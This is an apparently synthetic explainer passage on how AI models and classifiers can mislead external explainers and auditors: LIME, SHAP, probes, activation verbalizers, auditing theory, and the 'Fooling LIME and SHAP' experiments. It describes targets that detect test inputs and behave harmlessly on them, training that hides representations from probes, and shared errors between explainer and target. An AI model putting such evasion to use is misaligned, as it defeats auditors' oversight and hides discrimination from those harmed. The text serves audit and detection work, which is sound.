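# How AI models can mislead external explainers, and the errors that explainers and models share

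## External explainers and the ways they can be wrong

An external explainer is a separate method or model that describes why a *target model* (or target) behaves as it does. Most such descriptions are *post-hoc explanations*, computed after training for a target that was not built to explain itself. An explanation is *faithful* if it reflects what the target computes or represents. A clear and plausible explanation can still be unfaithful, and a reader cannot judge faithfulness from the wording alone.

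Suppose a bank uses a machine-learning model to score loan applications, and an auditor wants to know whether the model uses race. Loans are a standard case in this field. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) begins with them and notes the continuing debate over what explanation people are entitled to under European law when an automated system turns them down. The auditor could start without an explainer by comparing the average scores of two racial groups. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) use this difference, called the demographic parity gap, in one of the simulated audits in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* A large gap shows that the groups fare differently, but the auditor needs an explainer to find out whether the cause is a race field on the form, a postcode that stands in for race, or a difference in income.

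### Explainers that only query the target

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, treats the target as a sealed box. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to explain one decision at a time. The auditor picks a refused application, x. The program makes many altered copies of it, each with a random selection of its features switched off. In a text this means deleting words; on a loan form it could mean replacing an entry with one from another applicant. The program sends every copy z to the target and records the score f(z). It then gives each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance D from the original:

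π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

The constant σ sets how quickly the weight falls. Finally the program fits a linear model g by minimising the weighted squared error

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

where z′ is a list of ones and zeros recording which features the copy kept. A cap on the number of features keeps the result short. The coefficients of g are the explanation: so much for income, so much against for race.

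The linear model only has to match the target near x. Ribeiro and colleagues stress that a feature can matter a lot for one applicant and hardly at all across the whole population, or the reverse. If the target's scores bend sharply even close to x, no linear model will fit them well, though the program can measure how bad the fit is on its own samples.

SHAP starts from a question in game theory: how should players who earned a payoff together divide it? Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as the players and the score as the payoff. The contribution of feature j is

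φ(j) = Σ [ |J|! (d − |J| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(J ∪ {j}) − v(J) ]

Here d is the number of features, and the sum runs over every subset J of the other features. The value v(J) is the target's average score when the features in J keep the applicant's values and the rest vary. The bracket on the right is the change in average score from adding feature j to J. The fraction in front is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of J come before j.

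With two features the arithmetic fits on a napkin. Suppose the bank's model gives these scores, and applicants fall equally into the four cells:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Low income | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The applicant has a high income, belongs to group B and scores 0.5. The average score over everyone is 0.45. Fixing only the high income raises the average to 0.7, and fixing only membership of group B lowers it to 0.3. Adding race before income therefore changes the average from 0.45 to 0.3, and adding it after income changes it from 0.7 to 0.5. Race's contribution is the mean of these two changes, −0.15 and −0.20, which is −0.175. Income's contribution is likewise the mean of 0.25 and 0.20, which is +0.225. The average and the two contributions add up to the applicant's score (0.45 + 0.225 − 0.175 = 0.5). Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy,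 and they showed that only one additive scheme has both it and two other reasonable properties. They also proved that a particular choice of weights makes LIME's regression return exactly these contributions. The regression is useful in practice because the number of feature subsets doubles with every added feature.

How the remaining features "vary" matters a good deal to the auditor. Lundberg and Lee define v through the conditional expectation, so that features left out of J follow the pattern they have among people who resemble the applicant on J. Günther and colleagues use the common interventional version, which draws the remaining features from the whole population regardless of J. Suppose the model ignores race and uses only the postcode, giving 0.8 in the north of the city and 0.4 in the south. The two racial groups are equal in size, nine in ten of group A live in the north, and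 nine in ten of group B live in the south. For an applicant from group B in the south, interventional SHAP assigns race exactly 0 and postcode −0.2. The conditional version assigns race −0.08 and postcode −0.12, because knowing someone's race changes the expected postcode. Both answers are correct for the same model. An auditor can conclude from the interventional 0 that the race field has no effect, but not whether other features act as proxies for race.

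LIME and SHAP both test a model on artificial applications, some of which combine income, postcode and race in ways that rarely occur. The model can treat these inputs differently from real ones, and researchers have misled both methods this way.

### Explainers that read activations

Suppose the bank switches to a large language model that reads the whole file, including the covering letter. The file has no race field, but a name, a school or a street may suggest race. As the model processes the file, each layer computes long lists of numbers, called *activations*, and passes them to the next layer. An auditor who can obtain these activations can use other tools.

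The simplest external explainer is a *probe*, a small classifier trained to detect one property from a model's activations. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) uses the linear form softmax(Wh + b), which multiplies the activations h by a table of weights W, adds constants b and turns the result into probabilities. The auditor collects activations for thousands of applicants who have stated their race, fits W and b on most of them and tests the probe on the rest. This process doesn't change the target model, and Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers.

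If the probe does well on the held-out applicants, information about race is present at that layer in a form that a linear formula can extract. This does not show that the target *uses* the information, because a layer may carry race, as it carries the spelling mistakes in the letter, with no effect on the score. Nor does a failed probe prove that the information is absent, because the activations may hold it in a form that no linear formula can extract. Alain and Bengio give the example of a photograph of a lion stored as raw bytes. The bytes contain the information that the photograph shows a lion, but a person could not readily extract it by reading them.

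A probe covers one property, chosen in advance, and needs labelled examples of it. A *verbalizer* is a language model that takes in a target's activations and describes them in words. One kind is the *activation oracle*, trained to answer questions about the activations it receives. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, give the oracle a prompt that names the layer, holds a placeholder for each activation vector and contains a question, such as whether the text suggests the applicant's race. At each placeholder the program adds the target's vector v to the oracle's own internal vector h, after rescaling v to the same length:

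h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Training uses about a million examples with known answers. Some concern the instructions a model received, some are yes-or-no questions about a text, and some require the oracle to predict the words just before or after the activations. In this work the oracle and the target are both fine-tuned from the same *base model*, a pretrained model that developers train further to make others. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the training teaches the oracle to express uncertainty, so it often answers even when its confidence is low, and that its answers do not reveal any mechanism.

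The question itself can also be a cue. If the auditor asks whether the target represents the applicant as Black, the oracle can produce a plausible reply from the question alone. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, raise this objection in favour of their own method, which involves no question. A *natural language autoencoder*, or NLA, has two parts, both of which start as copies of the target. The verbalizer receives one activation vector in the place where a word would normally enter the network, and writes a few short passages about it. The reconstructor, a copy cut off after the layer in question, receives only this text and must rebuild the original vector. Training minimises the average squared distance between the original h and the rebuilt version ĥ:

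L = E ‖h − ĥ‖²

The usual measure of success is the *fraction of variance explained*:

FVE = 1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖²

The vector h̄ is the average activation, so the denominator is the error of a baseline that always returns the average, regardless of the text. If the baseline's error is 0.50 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.70. An FVE of 0 means the NLA does no better than the baseline, and 1 means perfect recovery.

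The reconstructor is trained by ordinary regression and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning. The verbalizer samples several descriptions and receives a higher reward for those that help the reconstructor get closer to h. Since this objective does not require readable text, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both parts on summaries written by another model. During the main training, they add a penalty for drifting too far from that starting style.

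The objective also doesn't require the text to be true. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a good reconstruction proves only that the text contains enough information to pick out the activation, much as a passport number picks out a person without describing them. Dingeto (2026) makes the same point about single claims in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*. If changing "nurse" to "teacher" in the description doesn't change the rebuilt vector, training doesn't favor the true word.

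The objective can also fail to reward a true statement. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, imagine an activation of length 1 that is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The correct description "horizontal" rules out half the possibilities. But left and right average to zero, so the best possible reconstructor still has an expected squared error of 2, the same as with no description.

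Verbalizers produce *confabulations*, which are fluent claims that neither the activations nor the input supports. Lek and colleagues look for them by splitting a description into single claims and comparing each with the source text. This method can check "the applicant is a nurse" but not "the model regards this applicant as a risk", because the source text contains no sentence to compare the second claim with.

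### What the auditor has access to

With *query access*, the auditor submits applications and receives scores, which is enough for LIME and SHAP. With *activation access*, the bank also supplies internal numbers for chosen inputs, and the auditor can fit a probe. With *weight access*, the auditor has the model's parameters and can run the model, edit its internal states or train it further. Building an NLA in the usual way requires weight access, since both halves begin as copies of the target. The bank could build one and lend it to the auditor, but the auditor would then rely on the bank for both the explainer and the model.

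Policy papers mostly classify access to a model by type of "box". Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish black-box access (queries only), grey-box access (some internal information), white-box access (everything, including weights) and outside-the-box access, which covers training data, documentation and internal test results. The boundaries vary between papers. Casper and colleagues count inner activations as a possible part of grey-box access, while *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists full activations under white-box. Goyal and colleagues use a finer scale that goes from the final output to the raw score and then back through the hidden layers one by one. They also treat the number of queries and the auditor's computing power as separate resources.

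People still disagree about how much access auditors should get. Companies resist giving more because it can expose trade secrets and private data. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define it. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) try to fill this gap with three levels of access, which combine black-, grey- or white-box access with increasing amounts of information about the model. Casper and colleagues suggest a compromise in which auditors can run any analysis through an interface but cannot copy the parameters.

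Access also determines what the auditor must take on trust. An auditor who can only query the model can't be sure that the model answering is the one that decides on loans. Goyal and colleagues simulate a version of this problem, in which a developer answers a query with the model's response to a different input. The auditor can't be sure that activations sent by the bank are the right ones either. An auditor who has the weights can run the model independently, but must still verify that they are the weights the bank uses.

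### Three kinds of failure

Suppose the auditor's tools turn up no sign that the model uses race, and suppose this is wrong.

Someone may have set up the target so that the explainer receives harmless information. The bank's engineers could add a component that recognises LIME's artificial applications and scores those on income alone, while real applicants still get a score that depends on race. Casper and colleagues warn of a milder form, in which developers who know the tests adjust the model's outputs on the test cases but leave the underlying flaw in place. In a language model, further training might change how information about race is represented so that a familiar probe misses it. In each case, the explainer can work as designed, correctly describing the behaviour it receives.

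An explainer can also be wrong without any tampering. LIME may have drawn too few samples or fitted a straight line to a curve. An oracle's answer may be a guess. An NLA reads a single layer, and the information about race may be in another. Such an omission is harder to notice than a false claim, because a false claim gives the auditor something to check.

The remaining possibility is a *shared error*, a mistake that the explainer and the target make on the same case. For example, a base model's training text might tie certain surnames to unstable work. The bank's model, fine-tuned from that base, marks down applicants with those surnames. The verbalizer, fine-tuned from the same base, describes the resulting activation as "applicant with an irregular employment history". The file contains no such history, but the auditor reads what looks like a lawful reason for refusal. If the auditor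 then checks the description with another model of the same family, and that model accepts it too, there is *false agreement*, in which two checkers accept the same false claim. Checked against the file alone, the description looks like an ordinary confabulation, even though it may match the activation quite well.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2025) describes why such cases are hard to interpret. A verbalizer can report something that the target model added to the activation, or it can recover the input text from the activation and fill in the rest from its own knowledge. When the two models have the same knowledge, both processes produce the same sentence, so we can't tell from a correct answer which one the verbalizer used.

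### Evidence that could tell them apart

The three failures respond to different changes, so the auditor can vary one thing at a time. To check for an arranged target, the auditor changes how the queries look. If the bank supplies a log of past decisions, the auditor can test whether the rule that LIME or SHAP found also predicts real applicants' scores. If the rule predicts scores for artificial applications but not for those in the log, that suggests the target treats the two differently, although a poor linear fit could produce a similar mismatch. The auditor can help separate these explanations by repeating the test with altered applications that closely resemble the real ones.

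To look for a fault in the explainer, the auditor keeps the target fixed and changes the explainer, for example by drawing new random samples for LIME or training a fresh probe on new applicants. For an NLA, Dingeto proposes swapping in a reconstructor that had no part in training the verbalizer. If a phrase helps only the original reconstructor, it is a private code between that reconstructor and the verbalizer and does not describe the activation. Li and colleagues use a text-only control, in which the verbalizer gets the application and the question but no activations. If the verbalizer answers just as well, the test gives no evidence that the activations contributed anything. The auditor can also test whether the explainer finds the hidden property in a *model organism*, a model that researchers trained to have a known hidden property.

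These checks do little against a shared error if every replacement explainer comes from the same base model. The auditor then needs an explainer from a different base model, which is difficult because a verbalizer built for one family of models cannot simply read the activations of another. Models from different developers may also make the same mistakes, so evidence from outside the models is more useful. For example, the auditor could test pairs of applications that are identical except for the name, or check employment records to see whether the "irregular history" exists.

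Šekrst and Geld put most weight on intervention. The auditor finds the direction in the activations that a probe or an NLA associates with race, shifts the activations along it and records whether the loan score changes. The effect appears in the target's own output, so the check does not depend on the quality of the explainer's prose. A change in the score shows that this internal state influences the decision, but not that "race" is the right name for the state, which might equally encode postcode. A target that recognises test applications may also behave just as harmlessly during the intervention, so the auditor should use applications from the bank's ordinary traffic.

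## What has been proved about checking explanations from outside

The bank often runs the explainer itself, so a refused applicant has only the bank's word that the reason given is the real one. Several theorists have worked out what applicants or an auditor could establish without seeing the model. Most of their results are negative, but they depend heavily on who chooses the queries and what the auditor already knows about the model.

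### One explanation proves nothing

*The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares the remote service to a club bouncer. He turns people away because of their skin colour, which is illegal, so he tells them it is because of their shoes. A woman he turns away can see that she is wearing those shoes, but not whether he lets in other people who wear them.

The formal version divides an applicant's features into legitimate and discriminatory ones, where "discriminatory" covers anything the bank does not want to mention. A classifier is legitimate if changing only the discriminatory features never changes its decision. Le Merrer and Trédan require the bank to always give an explanation, which must be true of the applicant and consistent with the decision she received. The explanation should also hold as a general rule. For example, if the reason is "income below 20,000", the bank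 should refuse everyone with an income below 20,000. The applicant can check every condition except this last one.

Suppose the bank refuses her because of her race. Exactly half of all classifiers that use only legitimate features would also refuse her, because each classifier can be paired with one that makes the opposite decision in every case. The bank can therefore explain one of the classifiers that refuse her instead of its own. The reason she receives is true of her, fits the refusal and leaves out race, as an honest bank's reason might. No test of this single answer can distinguish this bank from an honest one.

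An auditor can learn more from two answers than from one. If two applicants agree on every legitimate feature but get different decisions, the bank must have used something else. Le Merrer and Trédan call them an *incoherent pair*, and they prove that such a pair exists exactly when the classifier uses a discriminatory feature. An auditor who tried every possible input would find any such pair, but trying them all is rarely feasible. Finding no pair in a partial search doesn't prove that the bank used only legitimate features. Even a full search would miss a model that uses postcode as a stand-in for race if postcode is on the list of legitimate features.

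To see how long a search might take, they trained 30 small neural networks on the German Credit data, which describe 1,000 bank clients by 24 features. For each of 50 clients, they replaced four features (employment, combined sex and marital status, age, and foreigner status) with the values from each of the other 49, first one feature at a time and then all four at once.

| Feature swapped | Decisions that changed | Pairs needed for a 99% chance of a hit |
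|---|---|---|
| Employment | 1.86% | 246 |
| Sex and marital status | 0.27% | 1,704 |
| Age | 1.40% | 327 |
| Foreigner status | 2.27% | 201 |
| All four | 4.25% | 107 |

The last column comes from the formula n = ln(0.01) / ln(1 − p), where p is the share of decisions that changed. Le Merrer and Trédan give higher numbers, from 160 to 2,555 pairs, but these match 99.9% confidence, not the 99% they state. Both sets of numbers are averages. For sex and marital status, the standard deviation across networks was 0.51 percentage points, almost twice the mean, so some networks would take much longer to expose than others.

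A few hundred queries is a lot for one applicant, and a bank can cap the number per customer, but a regulator could easily make that many. Stronger discrimination takes fewer queries to find. Suppose the bank approves half of the favoured group, and anyone it approves in the other group would also be approved in the favoured one. If the second group's approval rate is α times the first group's, the chance that a random pair is incoherent is 0.5 × (1 − α). At α = 0.8, the limit in the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's "80 percent rule", one pair in ten is incoherent, and 44 pairs give a 99% chance of finding one.

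This search compares only decisions. The auditor would find the same pairs if the bank explained nothing at all.

### How many cases it takes to check the explanations

To check whether the explanations are accurate, the auditor has to compare them with decisions about other people. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) consider an auditor, or a group of applicants pooling their letters, who has n cases drawn at random from the population. Each case comes with the bank's decision and explanation. The auditor can't choose the cases and has no other access to the model.

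They define a local explanation of a classifier f at a case x as a pair (R, g), where R is a region containing x and g is a simple rule that should match f inside R. *Anchors*, another method by the designers of LIME, fits this definition directly. An anchor is a box, such as "income between 20,000 and 25,000 and age under 30", with a single decision that holds for most people in it. Gradient explanations, which give the slope of the model's score in each feature, amount to a linear rule in a small ball around x, and LIME is similar.

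The *local loss* is the share of people in the region for whom the rule gives the wrong decision:

L(x) = Pr[ g(x′) ≠ f(x′) | x′ in R ]

The auditor sets a threshold γ, say 10%, and tries to estimate the share of explanations whose local loss is at least γ. An average loss would be less useful because it would not distinguish a few terrible explanations from many mediocre ones. The *locality* λ is the share of the population in the smallest region the explainer uses.

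Whether the auditor can judge a rule depends on λ, the share of people who fall in the rule's region, because the auditor needs cases from that region other than the applicant's. If the region holds one person in 10,000 and the auditor has 1,000 cases, there is about a 90% chance that none of them will be another person in the region. Accuracy is also easy to achieve in a tiny region. If the region contains only x, a rule that repeats the decision has a local loss of zero but is worthless as an explanation.

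Most of the proof goes into showing that an auditor can fail even by combining thin evidence from thousands of regions. Suppose, for example, that every explanation predicts approval and the threshold γ is 15%. At bank A, the rule is always right in half of the regions and wrong for 20% of people in the other half. At bank B, it is wrong for 10% of people in every region. Half of bank A's explanations exceed the threshold and none of bank B's do, but an auditor with one case per region sees the rule fail in about 10% of cases at both banks and can't tell them apart. Two cases per region would help, because the rule fails for both people in 2% of regions at bank A and 1% at bank B. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct classifiers that remain indistinguishable even with many cases per region, and the number of cases for which this holds grows as the auditor asks for more precision.

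Their lower bound holds for every auditing method and almost any population with at least one continuous feature. For each such method there is a classifier, and an explainer that uses boxes with constant decisions, such that the estimate is wrong with probability at least 1/3 whenever

n ≤ c₀ / ( ε · λ^(1 − c₁ε) )

Here c₀ and c₁ are constants, and ε, which must be below 1/48, is the larger of the two error margins the auditor allows. As ε shrinks, the exponent approaches 1, so the amount of data required becomes roughly proportional to 1/λ.

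The upper bound comes from a simple procedure. The auditor splits the cases into two piles and uses the second to check the explanations in the first. This works for any classifier and any explainer of this type with about

1/ε₂² + 1/(λ γ² ε₁²)

cases, ignoring logarithmic factors, where ε₁ is the margin on the threshold and ε₂ the margin on the final estimate. The dependence on λ is again 1/λ. The procedure isn't cheap even where regions are large. With γ at 10%, both margins at 0.1 and 95% confidence, it asks for more than 52,000 people in each region.

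### How small the regions get

To show that λ can be tiny, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg describe a population with d features that lies on three spheres, one just inside another. The bank approves everyone on the inner and outer spheres and refuses everyone on the middle one. Suppose the explanation for an approved applicant on the outer sphere is a ball around her and a linear rule that applies inside it. A large ball includes so much of the curved surface that no flat boundary can separate the layers. A small ball covers only a cap of each sphere, and in high dimensions a cap contains a tiny share of the surface. They prove that, when d is at least 5, either the rule is wrong for at least a sixth of the people in the ball or the ball contains at most 3^(1−d) of the population.

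For d = 20 this is 3^(−19), so an auditor drawing people at random would need about 1.16 billion draws, on average, to find one person from the applicant's region. Twenty features is not many for a loan file; the German Credit data have 24.

The figure of 1.16 billion measures how empty the region is. It is not a proven minimum for the audit, because the lower bound applies to boxes with constant decisions, whereas the spheres example uses balls with linear rules. If we put λ = 3^(−19) into the lower bound anyway, with margins of 1%, the constants in the proof guarantee failure only up to about 8.4 million cases, which is still far more than most auditors could collect. The spheres are also an unusual population. With 20 features, the outer radius exceeds the middle one by less than a millionth, so the bank reverses its decision over a difference that would hardly show on a real form.

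The lower bound is also a worst case because the explainer in its proof predicts approval everywhere, even for applicants the bank has just refused. Under the rules of the bouncer problem, this would expose the explainer immediately. The theorem does not directly cover explainers that must at least agree with the decision they explain, though the difficulty of empty regions remains for them too.

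Claims about how small regions are in real use rest largely on argument so far. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg argue that explanations of images must have extremely small regions, since a rule fitted to the pixels of one photograph would hardly work on any other. They accept that anchors can be auditable on tables with few features, because the method looks for large boxes. *Learning Conditional Averages* (2026) supports the negative result for anchors by a different approach. It represents cases as points in a graph, where tiny regions correspond to a large independence number, meaning a large set of points with no links between them.

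The bounds do not apply to SHAP, because it specifies neither a region in which its contributions should hold nor a rule to test there. Passing the audit would also not be enough to earn trust, since Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg point out that a provider could achieve a small local loss and still mislead people in a more targeted way.

### Letting the auditor choose the queries

The 1/λ barrier exists because the auditor must wait until a randomly drawn person falls in the right region. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) lets the auditor choose the queries instead. To check an anchor, the auditor draws n people from inside its box and counts how many get the predicted decision. The probability that the measured accuracy is off by Δ or more is at most 2·exp(−2Δ²n). For a margin of five percentage points and 95% confidence, 738 queries are enough, however small the box.

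The auditor does need realistic applicants from inside the box. If the auditor can get them only by sampling the population at random, finding them brings back the factor of 1/λ. If the auditor makes them up, the bank may recognise them as tests.

The main results in *XAudit* assume that the bank is truthful and that the auditor knows what type of model it uses. Explanations can then greatly reduce the auditor's work. Suppose the model is linear and the auditor wants to know whether race ever changes a decision. A *counterfactual explanation* gives the nearest case with the opposite decision. The shortest path across a flat boundary is at right angles to it, so the differences between the two cases are proportional to the model's weights. If race has any weight, it differs between the applicant and her counterfactual, so the auditor needs only one query. Anchors may not help at all in the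 worst case.

For a decision tree, the natural explanation is the path of yes-or-no tests that led to the decision. Yadav and colleagues audited trees using these paths, on credit-default data and with trees up to 15 levels deep. At the greatest depth, their auditor needed 54 queries on average to find out that the tree used the applicant's sex, compared with 905 for testing random pairs that differed only in sex.

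Much of this advantage disappears if the bank may lie. Even if the decisions are real and only the explanations are false, checking an anchor to within Δ takes on the order of 1/Δ² queries, while an auditor testing random pairs can detect a feature that matters in a share Δ of them with about 1/Δ pairs. At Δ = 1% and 95% confidence, checking the anchor takes roughly 18,400 queries and testing pairs takes about 300 pairs. Yadav and colleagues conclude that an auditor who suspects lying does better to ignore the anchors and test pairs. This is the same search for incoherent pairs as in the bouncer problem.

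### Correct explanations that carry no information

Now suppose the bank is honest and computes its explanations exactly. In a paper revised in November 2026, Günther and colleagues study what the auditor learns from these explanations. They start with the set F of all models that, as far as the auditor knows, the bank might be using. The score for an applicant x₀ narrows F to F_predict, the models that give her that score. The explanation narrows F_predict to F_explain, the models that also produce the same explanation.

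Nearly every explanation rules out some model, so ruling one out is a weak test. Günther and colleagues call an explanation *informative* if it also narrows what the model could do on other cases. More exactly, there must be a positive probability that some model in F_predict makes a set of predictions on a random sample of other cases that no model in F_explain can match.

The four-cell table from the earlier loan example passes this test. An applicant with a high income in group B scores 0.5, and SHAP assigns −0.175 to race and +0.225 to income. Suppose the auditor knows that scores lie between 0 and 1 and that the four cells are equally common. The contributions imply an average score of 0.45, so the other three cells must add up to 1.3. Race's contribution then implies that high earners in group A score 0.8 more than low earners in group B. So high earners in group A score at least 0.8,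 low earners in group B at most 0.2, and low earners in group A between 0.1 and 0.5. Before the explanation, the auditor knew only that each of these three scores was between 0 and 1.

This kind of inference fails when F is very large. Suppose F contains all differentiable functions, and the auditor has the slope at x₀ as the explanation, plus any finite list of other cases. With continuous features, none of those cases coincides exactly with x₀, so some small region around x₀ contains none of them. If a model has the right score at x₀ but a different slope, we can smoothly change it inside that region to give it the reported slope, and leave it unchanged everywhere else. The altered model has the reported explanation and makes the same predictions as before on every listed case, so the explanation rules out no set of predictions for those cases.

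Even tiny wiggles on an otherwise linear model are enough for this argument. A limit on how steep the model may be doesn't help, because the slope can still change abruptly. What does help is a limit on how fast the slope changes. If it changes by at most β per unit of distance, a step of length t in a direction where the slope at x₀ is s gives

f(x₀ + t) ≥ f(x₀) + s·t − (β/2)·t²

With s = 0.5, β = 1 and t = 0.2, the score must rise by at least 0.08, so the auditor can rule out every model in which the score falls there.

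SHAP uses more of the model than a gradient does, so its failure is less obvious. The contributions for x₀ depend on the model's overall average and on its scores at points that share at least one exact feature value with x₀. If all features are continuous, the people in a random sample almost surely share no values with x₀. A decision tree of unlimited depth can put each of them in a tiny leaf of their own, give that leaf any score, and offset the change in the average by adjusting scores elsewhere. The SHAP values stay the same, so the auditor can't learn anything from them about how the model scores the sample.

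Limiting a tree's depth lets a sample reveal some information about its SHAP values. A tree with K levels has at most 2^K leaves, and once fitting the sample takes all of them, the tree can no longer be built to produce arbitrary SHAP values. The gain may be small, because a tree with 20 levels can have over a million leaves, and this argument requires a sample of about that size. The negative theorem is also limited, because it assumes continuous features, whereas thousands of applicants share a value such as "group B".

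Günther and colleagues find much the same pattern elsewhere. For trees of unlimited depth, an anchor is informative if its accuracy is exactly 100%, but not if it is any lower. A counterfactual is informative if it is guaranteed to be the nearest one, but the search methods used in practice do not guarantee this. The negative results hold for any finite number of explanations, provided that the anchors do not overlap.

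One can object that this standard is too severe. An explanation excludes a model only if the two are strictly incompatible, however far-fetched the model is. If the model could be any function, then by this measure an auditor could learn nothing about the next applicant from even a million observed decisions. People do learn from such data, by treating far-fetched models as improbable. Günther and colleagues leave a version based on probabilities to future work, and they do not regard explanations as useless for debugging or exploring data. When the stakes are higher, they advise publishing a limit on the model's complexity along with the explanation, so a bank that sends out SHAP values should also state how deep its trees are.

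### What deeper access would change

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg see only one solution, which is to give a third-party auditor more access to the model, perhaps to its parameters or its training data. They leave open which kind of access would be enough. With the parameters, the auditor could recompute the bank's explanations. For a decision tree, the auditor could also read off the depth, which supplies the missing limit on complexity, but a large neural network has no equally convenient number.

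Cryptography offers a partial substitute, which Le Merrer and Trédan had suggested as a direction for research. In *ExpProof* (2025), the bank commits to a fixed set of weights and attaches a *zero-knowledge proof* to each LIME explanation. The proof lets a customer verify that the bank computed the explanation correctly from those weights, without revealing them. This prevents the bank from explaining one model while using another to make decisions. But a correctly computed explanation may still be uninformative.

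None of these theorems covers explainers that read activations. Günther and colleagues restrict their results to tables of features and leave text and language models to future work. The auditing bounds require a region and a rule, and a verbalizer's sentence about one activation provides neither. To compute a local loss for "the applicant is a nurse", an auditor would first have to decide which other inputs the sentence covers and what counts as an error on them. So neither the estimate of 1/λ cases nor the guarantee that enough cases will settle the question applies to verbalizers.

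*XAudit* defines a property as *testable* by queries if any two models that give the same output for every input either both have the property or both lack it. Whether race ever changes a model's decision is testable in this sense, but whether the model represents race in its twentieth layer is not, because two networks can give every applicant the same score while only one of them represents race in that layer. No number of queries could confirm or refute a verbalizer's description of such a state, so the auditor needs the activations.

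## Experiments with classifiers built to mislead LIME and SHAP

A bank can hide its use of race with a simpler classifier than the ones in these proofs, by treating the artificial applications that LIME and SHAP send differently from real ones. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) built classifiers that do this and recorded what the two explainers reported.

### The founding experiment

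The experiments used three public data sets. COMPAS holds records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, which the news organisation ProPublica collected to study a tool for predicting reoffending. German Credit holds records of bank clients, which Le Merrer and Trédan also used in their search for incoherent pairs. Communities and Crime combines American census and police figures for whole communities.

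The planted bias was crude. The COMPAS classifier labelled every African American defendant high-risk and everyone else low-risk. The credit classifier accepted men and rejected women. The third classifier predicted little violent crime wherever the white population was above average.

Each classifier also had a disguised version that followed the biased rule on nearly all real cases but a harmless rule on artificial ones. The harmless rule used one or two columns of random numbers or, for the credit data, the ratio of loan payments to income.

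A reliable explainer would rank race or gender first for both versions, since both classify real people in much the same way. LIME and SHAP did so for the openly biased classifiers, but for the disguised ones they shifted the importance to the harmless features on all three data sets. *SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) repeated the COMPAS part with the original code and got nearly identical results. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) counted the failures in ten experiments of this kind on credit and criminal-justice data. In nine of them, LIME and SHAP ranked the sensitive feature first for at most 5% of cases. In the tenth they did better, but still ranked a harmless feature first more often than the sensitive one.

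LIME and SHAP test a model on made-up applicants, many of whom are unlike anyone in the data, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years in the same job. When Chauhan and colleagues plotted COMPAS records in two dimensions, LIME's artificial copies were visibly separate from the real defendants. A model can give any answer for such cases without changing its decisions about real people. An explainer can therefore describe those answers correctly and still be wrong about how the model treats every real applicant. This can happen without any intent to mislead, because an ordinary model has learned nothing about such cases and may score them arbitrarily.

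Counting only first place is a strict test, though. Carmichael and Scheirer (2022), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, scored the whole ranking by its correlation with the features the classifier actually used. Even a perfect explanation scores well below 1 on this measure, because the true ranking has one feature at the top and all the others tied. For LIME on COMPAS, the score fell from 0.31 to 0.23 when the disguise used one random column, and to 0.10 when it used two. For SHAP, it fell only from 0.29 to 0.24 in both cases. If race lost first place but stayed near the top, the score would drop only slightly, as SHAP's did, and an auditor who read the whole list might still notice race.

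### Why SHAP was harder to mislead

LIME makes its copies by adding random noise to the applicant's features. SHAP keeps some features unchanged and fills in the rest from reference data, so many of its copies look like plausible people. In Carmichael and Scheirer's experiments, the disguised classifiers distinguished LIME's copies from real cases with 99% accuracy, and SHAP's copies with between 71% and 85% accuracy.

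When the classifier mistakes a real applicant for an artificial one, it decides her case by the harmless rule instead of the biased one. On German Credit, the classifier built to mislead SHAP agreed with the biased rule on only 83% of real cases, so the bank would have had to discriminate less to hide its discrimination from SHAP. The classifiers built to mislead LIME agreed with the biased rule at least 99% of the time.

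SHAP also benefits from local accuracy, the property that the contributions must add up to the applicant's real score. Suppose the biased rule refuses an applicant (score 0), the harmless rule would approve her (score 1), and the target detects every artificial copy. The real answer then enters SHAP's formula only when all d features have her own values. That term has a weight of (d − 1)!/d! = 1/d for each feature, so the missing point is spread evenly, and with ten features each gets −0.1. The explanation shows that something lowered her score, but race gets no more of the blame than any other feature. If the target misclassifies some of the more lifelike copies as real, race begins to stand out. LIME has no such constraint, and one real application among its usual 5,000 copies hardly affects the fit.

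SHAP is easier to mislead than LIME when the target model is only moderately good at recognising artificial inputs, but LIME is affected more when the model recognises them very well. Chauhan and colleagues varied this ability, which they measured with the F1 score. The score runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed artificial inputs and false alarms. SHAP's explanations began to degrade at an F1 of about 0.5 and got worse gradually, while LIME's held up until about 0.75 and then failed quickly.

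### Detecting the mismatch

If a target classifier treats artificial applications differently, its outputs for them will be inconsistent with its outputs for similar real applications. Carmichael and Scheirer's test, CAD-Detect, looks for this inconsistency. It uses conditional anomaly detection (CAD), which looks for outcomes that are unusual in their circumstances, such as snow in July.

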